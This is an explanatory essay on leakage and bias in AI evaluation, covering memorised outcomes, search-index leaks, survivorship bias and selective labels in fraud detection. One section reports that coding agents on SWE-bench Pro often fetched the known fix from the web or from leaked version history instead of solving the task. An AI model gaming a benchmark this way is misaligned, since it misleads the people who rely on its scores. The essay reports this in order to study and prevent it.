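Even if the team restores the case file, later facts can reach the model through other records it can search. Suppose the insurer's model can search the company's letters, past claims and claims handbook, and the team tests it on a claim from March 2024. If the team built the search index in 2026, the results may include the letter that told this customer the decision, or a later edition of the handbook with a rule the company added after this dispute.

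The best evidence on this problem comes from coding agents. In SWE-bench Pro, a public benchmark, agents try to make changes that programmers have already made to real software projects, and hidden tests check their solutions. The programmers' own solutions are often available online.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Naman Jain of Cursor investigated how often agents take advantage of this. Jain had an AI agent read the transcripts of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. The auditing agent did not know which attempts had passed. It judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. In 57% of all attempts the model had found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it had found it in the project's version history, which the test environment included by mistake.

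Jain then closed both routes. The stricter environment removes the version history before the agent starts and restores it only for scoring. It also blocks internet access, except to download the software packages a project needs.

| Model | Original environment | Strict environment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 at maximum effort | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |

Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, lost the most in the study. Opus 4.6, an older model, lost less than a point, and OpenAI's models generally lost less than the newer Claude models. Newer models seem better at finding leaks, so a test that was adequate for one generation may not be adequate for the next.

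These figures also suggest that Opus 4.8 often retrieved fixes it didn't need. If 63% of its successes came from retrieval, those successes made up about 55% of all tasks (0.63 × 87.1%). The score fell by only 14 points, so the model could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without the answer. This estimate is rough, because blocking the internet also removes legitimate documentation and the post gives no error rate for the auditing agent. Jain adds that agents looked for the answer more often when they were instructed to keep working without stopping.

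*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in SWE-bench Pro, and estimated that the version history alone raised scores by up to 6.9%. The benchmark's predecessor, SWE-bench, has since removed later history from its test environments. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes tests that also block web access and the version history. When the team can't fully block the history for an agent, it reads the transcripts afterwards and counts any success that used the history as a failure. It accepts that agents will miss some useful context, such as links in the original request.

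Leaks can also come from the tools. In one of Jain's examples, an agent tried to reproduce a bug from 2019 using the copy of the program installed in the test environment. That copy dated from after the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent concluded that somebody had already fixed it and searched for the fix.

The hidden tests can cause the opposite problem by requiring details that nobody had decided when the request was written. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Some of their tests were written to check one specific solution, so they require details that the request never mentions. OpenAI has withdrawn its earlier recommendation of the benchmark. An insurer would make the same mistake if it marked a model wrong for failing to cite a document that the customer sent a month later.

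Removing all tools would stop the leak but make the test unrealistic, since the insurer's live model will be able to search past claims. Jain makes a similar point about coding agents and recommends that teams decide what they want to measure before they restrict access. In the insurer's test, the search index should contain only documents that existed on the as-of date. If the team tests claims from 24 different months, it needs either 24 versions of the index or a filter based on reliable dates. The team should also read a sample of transcripts, because the model may reach later facts by a route that nobody thought to close.

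### Near-copies on both sides of a split

Machine-learning teams often choose holdout cases at random. This works when cases are unrelated, but a company's records contain many near-copies. A burst pipe may lead to one claim from the owner of a flat and another from the neighbour below. An adjuster may close a claim and reopen it under a new number.

Suppose 15% of the insurer's claims have one such twin, and the team holds out a random 20% of all claims. If a held-out claim has a twin, there is an 80% chance that the twin is in the training data. So the training data includes a twin and its decision for 12% of the test claims. If the model gets 99% of those right and 85% of the others, it scores 86.7%.

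Some of that advantage is legitimate, because the live model will also receive claims that resemble older ones. But in about half of the pairs, the twin in the training data is the later one, so the model has been trained on a decision that had not yet been made on the as-of date. Searching for shared passages, as Thomson Reuters did with runs of 13 tokens, would catch a reopened claim with the same text. It would probably miss the two neighbours' claims, which describe the same leak in different words.

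Splitting by date, as the insurer's team did, works better. No test claim can have a later, near-identical claim in the training data, as long as the team sorts claims by the right date. If it sorts them by arrival date, a claim from November 2023 counts as training data even if the adjuster decided it in March 2024. The model would then learn from a decision made two months into the test period. To prevent this, people in finance also remove cases that straddle the boundary between the two periods.

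## What if the language model already knows the outcome?

Even if the insurer's team restores every claim file to its as-of date, restricts the search tools and splits the data by date, later facts can still enter the test through the language model. Suppose the team asks a model to judge a claim as of 2022, but the model's training cutoff is in 2025. Its developer trained it on three years of news, court rulings and industry reports published after the as-of date. Facts from those sources are now in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, where no check of the insurer's files will find them.

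A language model may have learned the outcome of a test case even if the case itself is not in its training data. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026) gives the example of a headline from 28 July 2020 about a loan to Kodak for making drug ingredients. Kodak's shares rose 318% the next day. A language model classified the headline as good news for the shares, with full confidence, but its answer would be the same whether it reasoned that the loan would help the company or remembered the surge, which the media covered widely.

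### Public events and private records

The risk is greatest for events that many people wrote about. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested how much of the economic record OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had a training cutoff of October 2023, could recall. Its figures for the closing level of the S&P 500 share index were off by an average of 0.61% for days before the cutoff and 16.9% for later days. When they gave it a day's front-page headlines from the *Wall Street Journal* without the date, it named the right year 98% of the time for days before the cutoff and 29% of the time for days after it.

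Published code fixes are public too, so a language model may have seen them in training, and blocking the internet can't stop it from recalling them. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, gave two Claude models the text of bug reports, without any code or file names, and asked which files the fixes had changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed all the right files for 65% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified and 12% of those in BeetleBox, a collection from other popular projects. Some of the gap may come from how many files each fix changed, because a fix that changes only one file is easier to get completely right. When the model had to name only one of the right files, it succeeded for 73% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified and 43% of those in BeetleBox.

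Private records are safer because a supplier's model normally wasn't trained on the insurer's claim files, so it can't reproduce whether the insurer paid a particular claim. But its training data may include public events that affect those claims. A model with a 2025 training cutoff may have information that a court rejected the insurer's reading of a flood clause in 2024, or that the owner of a roofing firm went to prison for fraud. On a claim from 2022 that involves either, the model has information that the adjuster lacked.

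A firm can also create the problem itself. Suppose the insurer continues a model's pre-training on its whole archive and then tests it on archived claims from 2024 and 2025, whose outcomes were in the training text. Removing the test claims' own files from that text doesn't solve this, because the outcomes also appear in emails, complaint reports, minutes of meetings and later editions of the handbook. A search for shared passages would miss most of these mentions.

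An archive may also mention the same outcome many times, and repetition makes the problem worse. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, reanalysed an experiment called Hubble, in which researchers put test questions with their answers into the pre-training text of one model but not of an otherwise identical one. A single copy raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 16 copies by 21 points and 256 copies by 40.

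The insurer can prevent this by training only on the part of the archive written before the holdout begins. It will probably want to train its final model on the whole archive, though, and it can't test that model on old claims. It would have to assume that the final model is at least as good as the one it tested.

### Instructions to ignore later knowledge

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to use only what people knew at the time. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore all information from after 2010, then asked it whether US economic growth in a given quarter was above 2.5%, as it was in about half of quarters. It answered correctly for 97.6% of the quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of those after. For quarters after its real training cutoff, its accuracy was 40%, but there were at most six of them.

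An instruction doesn't remove the outcomes from the model's weights. Even a fall in accuracy would not have shown that the instruction worked. A wrong answer about 2015 could be a real error, or the model could be imitating a forecaster who doesn't know the outcome. A right answer could come from skill or from memory. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that no set of such instructions can separate these explanations. The same holds for fine-tuning a model to forget, unless someone can inspect what the fine-tuning removed.

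Some tasks, such as copying a date or an amount out of a document, counting its words or identifying its language, are safe to test on old documents because later knowledge wouldn't change the right answer. Judging whether an article is optimistic is not safe, because a model that has read about the 2008 crash may call a cheerful 2007 article on house prices negative. For the insurer, finding the date of the damage on a claim form is safe to test on old files, but deciding whether the claim looks suspicious is not.

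### Why comparing scores before and after the cutoff fails

The usual check for leakage is to compare a model's scores on cases from before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier cases, the tester suspects it has memorised them. Zhang and Stadie ran this check on questions that no model could have memorised.

Their questions came from ForecastBench, which collects yes-or-no questions about real events from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. A forecast is a probability, P, and the outcome, Y, is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The error is the squared difference, (P − Y)², known as the Brier score, so a forecast of 0.5 always has an error of 0.25. Each model's score was the human crowd's error minus the model's error on the same question.

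Zhang and Stadie looked at how five leading models did on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's training cutoff. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half of their questions than on the later half, by 0.044 to 0.061. A tester who took such a gap as a sign of memorisation would have been wrong about all four, because the outcomes did not exist when their training data ended.

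The gaps actually came from recency. Training data that end in December 2025 include that month's polls, which help a model forecast an election in January more than one in July. The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of only 0.017, but it had the latest cutoff, so its questions covered the shortest period. When Zhang and Stadie tested all five models on questions from the same few months of 2026, every gap fell to 0.017 or less and none was significant.

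Recency and leakage both depend on the cutoff, so the scores show only their combined effect:

measured error = honest error − benefit from leakage

The honest error is the error the model would have had using only legitimate knowledge. Suppose a model's average error is 0.10 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.16 on later ones. If its honest error on the earlier questions would have been 0.16, leakage explains the whole difference. If it would have been 0.10, there was no leakage. In principle the honest error could be anything from 0.10 to 1, and testing on more questions would make the 0.10 more precise without narrowing that range.

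Equal scores on both sides of the cutoff are no reassurance. The earlier questions may have been harder, with leakage making up the difference.

### How much a partial memory helps

Models often remember an outcome only vaguely. Zhang and Stadie describe this with a weight, *w*, between 0 and 1, which is how far the leaked information pulls a forecast from its honest value towards the truth:

P = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × Y

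The remaining distance to the truth is (1 − w) times the original distance. The squared error is therefore (1 − w)² times the original squared error, so it falls by the fraction 1 − (1 − w)², or w(2 − w).

Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would forecast 0.5, and the event happens. The squared error is 0.25. If partial memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.75, the error falls by 75%, to 0.0625. Moving the forecast only 30% of the way, to 0.65, still cuts the error by 51%.

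The gain from leakage also depends on how wrong the forecast would have been without it. If a model would have given an event a 90% chance and the event happened, the squared error would have been 0.01, so leakage could reduce it by at most 0.01. If the model would have given a 10% chance, the squared error would have been 0.81, and the same move halfway to the outcome would reduce it by 0.61. Leakage therefore inflates scores most on surprising cases, which are often the ones a team most wants to test.

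The squared term applies only to probabilities. For answers that are either right or wrong, such as the insurer's agreement score, the gain is *w* times the share of cases the model would otherwise have got wrong. If a model would agree with the adjusters on 60% of difficult claims without remembering any decisions, and it reproduces a remembered decision on half of all difficult claims, it scores 60% + 0.5 × 40% = 80%.

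### Two ways to measure leakage

To separate leakage from recency, a tester needs information from outside the backtest. Zhang and Stadie give two estimators.

One test for leakage uses the model's training cutoff date. A model's legitimate knowledge fades gradually as events get further from the cutoff, but its memory of outcomes stops there, so a sudden worsening of the score at that point measures leakage. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. It assumes that the cutoff date is right, that nothing else changes abruptly on that date, and that the model received no later information through search tools or further training. It measures only the leakage near the cutoff, and can understate it because the internet may hold little text about events from the last few weeks before that date.

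The other estimator, difference-in-differences, uses a control model that cannot have seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the audited model's error rises from 0.10 before its cutoff to 0.16 after, while the control's error on the same questions rises from 0.17 to 0.21. The control's rise of 0.04 can't come from leakage, so only 0.02 of the audited model's 0.06 rise counts as leakage. Adding that 0.02 to 0.10 gives a leakage-adjusted error of 0.12 for the earlier questions.

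The control can be less accurate overall, but its error without leakage has to change over time by the same amount as the audited model's. An old, weak model often fails this condition because it has too little knowledge for recent information to improve its predictions. When it fails, the leakage estimate is too high.

The insurer is better placed than an outside tester to use either method. It knows the exact day its archive ends, whereas suppliers usually give only the month of their cutoffs. It should avoid a cutoff such as 1 January if new policy terms also start then. For the control, it could train a second copy of the model on the archive without the later documents. Retraining a leading model from scratch is too expensive for this, but continued pre-training of the kind Thomson Reuters did costs much less.

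### Tests with planted leaks

Zhang and Stadie built such a pair by continuing the training of two copies of an open-weight Qwen model. Both copies trained on the same 95 million tokens of ordinary text, mixed with invented news articles about 988 forecasting questions. One copy's articles stated the outcomes, while the other's were the same articles with the outcomes removed, so the second copy gained the same recent knowledge without the leak. The number of articles per question varied at random from 0 to 64.

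The leak had no measurable effect on questions without articles. One article per question reduced the squared error by about 0.01, 16 articles by about 0.04 and 64 by 0.063. The benefit was 13 times larger on the hardest fifth of the questions than on the easiest fifth. The formula w(2 − w) predicted this pattern well, except that it overestimated the gain on the hardest questions.

The discontinuity method detected the leak. The contaminated copy's score jumped by 0.052 at the artificial cutoff, while the clean copy's changed by 0.012, which is within the range of chance. But the true benefit of the leak averaged only 0.024 per question. Part of the difference arose because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", so the contaminated copy learned to lean towards "no", which hurt it after the cutoff, where more of the answers were "yes". A jump therefore shows that contamination is present,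 but its size may not match how much the contamination helped.

Zhang and Stadie tested the control method mainly in simulations, where its estimates were off by less than 0.001 on average. The simulated control matched the audited model perfectly, which real controls don't do.

### Results on commercial models

Zhang and Stadie then compared five models with GPT-5, which they chose as the control before looking at the results. They used 265 questions from before July 2025 and 1,207 from after.

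| Model | Gap between earlier and later questions | Gap after subtracting the control's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | +0.060 | +0.020 |
| MiniMax-M3 | +0.039 | 0.000 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.024 | −0.016 |
| GLM-4.7 | +0.009 | −0.031 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.006 | −0.034 |

All five models did better on the earlier questions, but none had a significant positive gap after the adjustment. The last two models had gaps significantly below zero, which suggests that GPT-5 was not a perfect match for them.

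These null results don't rule out leakage. The tests could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.046 to 0.098, depending on the model, so they could have missed a leak like the planted one. For Qwen, the supplier gives only the year of the cutoff, 2026, so the model may have seen outcomes on both sides of July 2025, and the method would miss a leak that helped equally on both.

The discontinuity method found one sign of a leak among current models. ForecastBench keeps forecasts that models made before the events happened, so these cannot contain leaks. Compared with such forecasts by two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.5's backtested score jumped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. The size of the effect is uncertain because the estimate uses only 60 questions from before the cutoff, and dates without a cutoff produced jumps of up to 0.048. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems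 with contest dates, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 9 to 10 percentage points more problems just before their cutoffs than just after, beyond what the control models' results would explain.

### Models trained only on text up to a date

The most thorough remedy is to train a separate model for each as-of date. For *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small models from scratch, with data cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens. Each pre-training run took around 2,000 A100 GPU-hours.

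Yan and colleagues also had to keep later facts out of the fine-tuning examples, because a modern language model that writes such examples can add facts from its own training data. They allowed each example to contain only words from a document of the right year, plus connecting words such as conjunctions and pronouns. An insurer that has a modern model rewrite its old files as training text runs the same risk.

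The researchers then had the models rate 61,290 company news headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for the share price. When each year's headlines were rated by the model whose training data ended the year before, a simulated strategy that followed the ratings had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20. When the newest model rated all the headlines, including those from years covered by its training data, the ratio was 3.65. The difference between the newest model's ratings and those of the dated models also predicted returns, with one standard deviation of difference corresponding to 0.264 percentage points of next-day return.

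He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, found less leakage. Their dated model, ChronoBERT, matched the Sharpe ratio of state-of-the-art models on a similar task, and they call the bias modest in that application. This is not far from the DatedGPT result, where the newest model's ratio was only 14% higher. He and colleagues also stress that the bias depends on the model and the task. A model needs little memory of what happened next to judge whether a headline is good news, but its forecast of economic growth in a given quarter may be pure recall.

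Dated models are too small to replace the ones companies use. The DatedGPT models score about as well on general tests as other models of their size. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), which describes similar models with cutoffs as early as 1999, recommends them as a benchmark. A tester can compare them with ordinary models of similar size to get a conservative estimate of the bias from knowing the outcome.

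### Masking names and dates

Masking replaces names, dates and figures with placeholders, in the hope that the model can't identify the event. It takes little effort but often fails. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the text of a call in which the furniture company Ethan Allen discussed its results with investors, and GPT-4o still named the company, quarter and year. It also identified every masked call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Even if it had failed to identify a call, that would not have proved that masking works, because the model might still recall what happened to the industry or the economy at that time.

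Masking can also remove information the model needs. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which this loss did more harm than the leakage. In the insurer's files, a customer's name is easy to remove and matters little. But the model can't judge a claim without the town, the date and the type of damage, which could identify a famous storm.

### Correcting the model's output

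A third group of methods changes how the model chooses its words. At each step, a language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the word more likely. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, introduce FinCAD, which estimates how much of each logit comes from memory and subtracts it:

corrected logit = (1 + α) × logit with the evidence − α × logit from memory

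The first logit comes from the normal prompt, with the financial data for the decision. The second comes from a prompt that contains only the company and the date and asks the model to recall what happened. The number α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the normal prompt gives "buy" a logit of 2 and "sell" a logit of 1, which makes "buy" 73% likely. The memory prompt gives them 3 and 0. With α = 0.5, both corrected logits are 1.5, so "buy" and "sell" are equally likely.

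FinCAD sets α separately for each company and date. It has the model complete a sentence about how the share price moved after that date and measures the model's confidence. A model may be confident about a company on every date because it rates the company as strong, and subtracting that opinion would remove legitimate reasoning. FinCAD therefore corrects only where the model's confidence is above its usual level for that company.

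Li and colleagues backtested trading decisions on five very large US companies. For Qwen2.5-14B, the correction cut the simulated returns for 2010–2020 by 45% on average. It hardly changed the returns for 2025, after the model's cutoff. The cut was 27% for a mid-sized company and 1% for a small one, as expected if the model remembers less about companies that receive less coverage.

They also ranked eleven models by their Sharpe ratios in 2010–2020 and compared this ranking with the one for 2025. A higher correlation between the two rankings means the 2010–2020 test was a better guide to which models would do well on new data.

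| Method | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.779 |
| Stronger instruction to ignore later knowledge | 0.482 |
| Masking of company names | 0.547 |
| FinCAD | 0.846 |

The improvement is small, and it disappeared when the researchers left out Qwen2.5-14B, though it remained when they left out any one of the other ten models. They used only one random seed and one later year. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a lower return doesn't prove that what FinCAD removed was memory.

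FinCAD roughly doubles the computation because it needs a second calculation for each word the model writes. It also needs access to the logits, which many commercial suppliers don't provide. The correction can also damage the model's other abilities. When it was applied at a fixed strength, one of five models lost 21 points on a test of school mathematics.

Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, use two small models instead of a memory prompt. They fine-tune one on text the large model should forget and the other on text it should keep, then use the difference between their logits to adjust the large model's logits. With a large model of 27 billion parameters and two small ones of 4 billion each, this adds about 30% to the computation. The adjustment made the large model much less likely to name company mergers it had memorised. It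 becomes unreliable when the small models format their answers differently from the large one.

Another approach is to discard forecasts that look memorised. Roy and colleagues tested five statistical methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data. The methods seemed to work, but when the researchers adjusted for differences between models, the AUROC fell to between 0.49 and 0.54, no better than chance. An earlier version of the paper reported a Sharpe ratio of 4.11 for a portfolio that used such a filter. The researchers withdrew that result after finding, among other errors, that they had charged trading costs to the competing strategies but not to their own.

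### Testing only after the cutoff

A tester can avoid the problem by using only cases decided after the model's training cutoff. This needs no special model, but it leaves little data. Six months is too short to judge most trading rules, but it would give the insurer about 25,000 claims. Lopez-Lira and colleagues advise against using a small sample from after the cutoff to confirm a result from earlier data, because it is too small to distinguish skill from memory. If there are enough later cases, they should be the main test.

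The usable period also shrinks when a team switches to a new model with a later cutoff. The team then has to drop any test claims that fall before the new cutoff, or wait for new ones, as it would in a live test.

Recency still affects these scores, because a model's training data is more current in the first months after its cutoff than a year later. If the insurer plans to keep the model for a year and its claims depend on recent prices or court rulings, it should also test the model on claims that arrived about a year after the cutoff.

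## Which cases are missing from an organisation's records?

Even a test that uses no later facts can mislead if some past cases are missing from its data. Finance researchers know this problem best from mutual funds, which pool many people's money to buy shares. Fund companies often close a bad fund or merge it into a better one, and many commercial databases list only the funds that still exist. Averaging past returns from such a database leaves out the failed funds and gives a figure that is too high. This error, caused by leaving out failed or removed cases, is called survivorship bias.

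### Funds that closed

Swedroe, in *How Survivorship Biases Happen*, describes a study by the fund-data firm Lipper. In 1986 there were 568 stock funds, and they returned 13.4% that year. By 1996, the 1986 return had risen to 14.7%, because 24% of the funds had disappeared and the new calculation used only the rest. The size of the bias follows from two numbers:

bias = share of cases missing × (average of the survivors − average of the missing cases)

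The bias is 1.3 points and 24% of the funds are missing, so the gap in returns between the surviving and vanished funds must be about 5.4 points. The vanished funds returned about 9.3% in 1986.

To measure survivorship bias properly, a researcher has to follow the funds that disappeared. Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, tracked every fund that existed at the end of 1976. When a fund merged into another, they calculated its return from the merger terms. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, cite this study and an earlier one for estimates of the bias between 0.1% and 0.9% a year.

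*Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) uses a larger database of 2,071 US stock funds from 1962 to 1995. The 725 funds that had disappeared by the end performed about 4% a year worse than the survivors. After adjustment for the kinds of shares the funds held, the average fund lagged its benchmark by 0.15% a month, but the average survivor lagged by only 0.07%. A database of only survivors would therefore hide about half of the shortfall.

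The bias was only 0.07% a year in one-year samples, but about 1% a year in samples longer than 15 years. Carhart and colleagues explain this by the way companies close funds, which seems to depend on several years of results. For example, a company might close any fund whose total return over three years falls below some limit. If a fund is still open when the sample ends, its final year's return has counted towards one of these checks, while its return from ten years earlier has counted towards three. The earlier returns have therefore been through more checks, and long samples contain more of them.

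Missing funds can also distort comparisons between the funds that remain. *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues, 1992) shows that past winners can appear to keep winning simply because the losers are gone. Risky funds tend to end up far ahead or far behind, and the ones that fall far behind shut down, so the risky funds left in the database have mostly done well throughout. In some of the paper's numerical examples, this effect is strong enough to explain the published evidence that past performance predicts future performance.

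Carhart and colleagues found the opposite in their data, where leaving out dead funds made performance look less persistent. If companies judge funds over several years, a fund with a terrible year stays open only if its other years are good, so the poor performers left in the database seem to recover. So a researcher who doesn't know why cases disappeared may not know in which direction a comparison is wrong.

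### Language-model traders and delisted stocks

Stock records have the same gap when they leave out companies that went bankrupt or left the exchange. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 164 papers on language models in finance and found that only two (1.2%) discussed survivorship bias. It adds that test questions written from news coverage rarely concern failed firms, because the press writes more about active ones. A model could do well on such questions and still be bad at predicting bankruptcy.

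Li, Kim and colleagues built a backtesting framework called FINSABER to measure how much narrow tests had overstated the performance of trading strategies run by language models. They examined two, FinMem and FinAgent, in which a model decides each day whether to buy, hold or sell a stock. The original tests of both covered six months and no more than six stocks.

They first repeated an earlier test on Tesla, Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft, covering October 2022 to April 2023. FinMem's published Sharpe ratio for Tesla was 2.68, but the repeat gave 0.40 with GPT-4o and 0.93 with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. On Microsoft, buying and holding the stock did better than FinMem with either model.

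They then extended the test of the same four stocks back to 2004, or as far as the data went. Finally, they replaced the four stocks with companies drawn from the S&P 500 as it stood at the start of each test period, including companies that later left the exchange. One selection rule picked five companies at random, which gave 91 different companies over the twenty years. Others picked stocks with strong recent returns or small price swings.

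| Test | Buy and hold | FinMem | FinAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, six months, with GPT-4o | −0.34 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Tesla, long record | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Netflix, six months, with GPT-4o | 1.33 | 0.90 | 1.17 |
| Netflix, long record | 0.62 | 0.29 | −0.51 |
| Random S&P 500 companies, 2004–2024 | 0.32 | −0.25 | 0.09 |
| Companies with strong recent returns, 2004–2024 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

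On the wider sets of stocks, FinAgent and FinMem both did significantly worse than buying and holding, and neither earned a significant return beyond what its exposure to the market would explain. They did worse in both good and bad years. When the index rose by at least 20% in a year, buying and holding had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.61, FinAgent 0.12 and FinMem −0.19. When it fell by at least 20%, the ratios were −0.28, −0.38 and −0.97.

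FinAgent did better on returns than on Sharpe ratio. On companies with strong recent returns, it earned 14.0% a year with lower volatility than buying and holding, which earned 9.9%. These figures are averages over many stocks and periods, so a few very large gains probably raised the average return much more than the average ratio. The language models may also have memorised some prices from their training data, but that would have improved their results.

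FINSABER changed both the period and the stocks, so the fall in the strategies' scores doesn't measure survivorship bias alone. Buying and holding needs no skill, so its results give a better idea of the size of the bias. Its Sharpe ratio averaged 0.57 on the four famous stocks over the long record and 0.32 on random members of the index. Most of this difference probably comes from choosing companies already known to have done well.

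### Cases an organisation did not keep

Organisations lose cases in similar ways. A software company's main code history contains only the changes that its engineers merged. The company may have deleted unmerged attempts, and bugs that nobody managed to fix never become test tasks because they have no reference solution. A coding agent that replays this history therefore gets only problems that an engineer could solve. If a business deletes the accounts of customers who leave, its support model learns from the customers who stayed, who may have had easier problems. A model that estimates project costs from final reports learns nothing from the projects that managers abandoned.

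Suppose 8% of the insurer's claims ended in court, and their files are with an outside law firm instead of in the archive. The model agrees with the company's decisions on 91% of the claims in the archive, but would agree on only 60% of those that went to court. By the formula above, testing on the archive alone overstates the agreement score by 0.08 × (91 − 60), or about 2.5 percentage points.

The insurer can't calculate this without the missing files, but it can count them by comparing its register of incoming claims with the archive. If 8% are missing and it knows nothing else about them, the true score is between 83.7% (the model is wrong on all of them) and 91.7% (it is right on all of them). Kong and colleagues similarly recommend starting in finance by testing on every company that existed at the time, including those that later disappeared.

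### Cases with no known outcome

A bank usually keeps the applications it declined, but it can't know whether those people would have repaid. An employer likewise never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which cases have known outcomes.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail, which Kleinberg and others studied again in 2018. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. The released defendants aren't a random sample, because the judge chose them, perhaps partly on courtroom impressions that nobody recorded.

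Missing records prevent an organisation from checking some of a model's errors, but not all of them. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes working for a company that made very small loans and wanted to test a model on its past decisions. When a loan officer had approved an application that the model would have declined, the company could check whether the borrower had repaid. When the officer had declined an application that the model would have approved, there was no loan, and so no repayment record. The company could therefore test whether the model would prevent bad loans, but not whether it would find good borrowers whom the officers had missed.

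Fraud data has the same problem. An insurer learns whether a claim is fraudulent only if someone investigates it, so a typical data set labels each claim as fraudulent, not fraudulent or uninvestigated. Teams often treat the uninvestigated claims as honest, because a model needs examples of both fraudulent and honest claims.

### The insurer's hidden frauds

Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 claims. Its adjusters investigate 1,000 of them and prove that 300 are fraudulent. If the investigations were correct, the total number of fraudulent claims is between 300 and 9,300, because any of the 9,000 uninvestigated claims could also be fraudulent. The true fraud rate could therefore be anywhere from 3% to 93%.

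The records can't rule out the upper figure, though it is implausible. The insurer can narrow the range by auditing 300 randomly chosen claims from the 9,000. If auditors find 6 frauds, or 2%, then an estimated 180 of the uninvestigated claims were fraudulent, which brings the total to about 480 and the fraud rate to 4.8%. This estimate rests on only six cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 65 to 390 hidden frauds, or an overall fraud rate of 3.7% to 6.9%.

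Suppose a model flags 250 of the 300 known frauds but only 18 of the 180 hidden ones, because it learned from the frauds that adjusters already suspected. Its recall, the share of frauds it catches, is 83% on the known frauds but 56% (268 of 480) on all of them. If the team treats uninvestigated claims as honest, those 18 correct flags also count as false alarms, so a model that found more hidden frauds would get a lower precision score.

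The random audit alone could not show that the model caught 18 hidden frauds. The audit found six frauds, and a model that catches 10% of hidden frauds would most likely catch none or one of them. The team would then estimate the model's recall at 52% or 58%. A better plan is to investigate every claim that the model flagged and the adjusters did not, and take the random sample from the rest. If the model flagged 200 such claims, the team would investigate all 200 to find the 18 frauds, and use the random sample to estimate how many frauds the model missed.

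Some statistical methods try to avoid audits by assuming that the company misses every kind of fraud equally often. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) uses this assumption to estimate the share of missed frauds while fitting the model. The method correctly treats a claim without proven fraud as undecided, since the claim may not have been audited or the audit may have missed the fraud. If the assumption held for this insurer, the model would catch hidden and known frauds at the same rate, but it catches 83% of known frauds and 10% of hidden ones.

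### Random audits

Random audits require the fewest assumptions of any remedy that gives a single estimate. The sample has to be random, and the auditors have to recognise the frauds in it. If they miss a third of the frauds, the insurer will underestimate the hidden frauds by a third. The main drawback is cost, since 98% of the audits in the example find nothing. Some audits also annoy honest customers.

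An insurer can make audits more productive by favouring suspicious claims without ignoring the others. Insurers typically investigate the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) compares this method with drawing claims at random, where each claim's chance of selection is proportional to its predicted chance of fraud. Under the random method, a claim with a 20% predicted chance of fraud is ten times as likely to be picked as one with a 2% chance.

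In their simulations, the usual strategy could fail to learn which features indicate fraud however many claims it investigated, because it never investigated claims it rated unlikely to be fraudulent. The random strategy learned these features correctly. Simulations are weaker evidence than a trial on real claims, and the conditions under which a strategy learns correctly are a conjecture. The calculation also assumes that a claim's chance of being fraudulent depends only on its recorded features, which may not hold if adjusters add claims based on hunches they don't record.

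To estimate the overall fraud rate from such a sample, the team must weight each result by the inverse of the claim's chance of selection. For example, a fraudulent claim that had a 1 in 50 chance of selection counts as 50 fraudulent claims.

The problem gets worse once a model decides which claims to investigate, because its choices determine which outcomes the next model can learn from. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this loop for decisions such as loans, and calls it naive to learn only from the accepted cases. If the insurer's model never flags a new type of staged accident, nobody will investigate those claims, and every later version will learn to treat them as honest. Continuing to audit a few low-scoring claims at random can prevent this.

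### Calculating the best and worst case

An organisation that can't run audits can still calculate limits, as with the 3% and 93% above. The limits are much closer together when comparing a model with the staff, because cases on which both agree don't affect the comparison.

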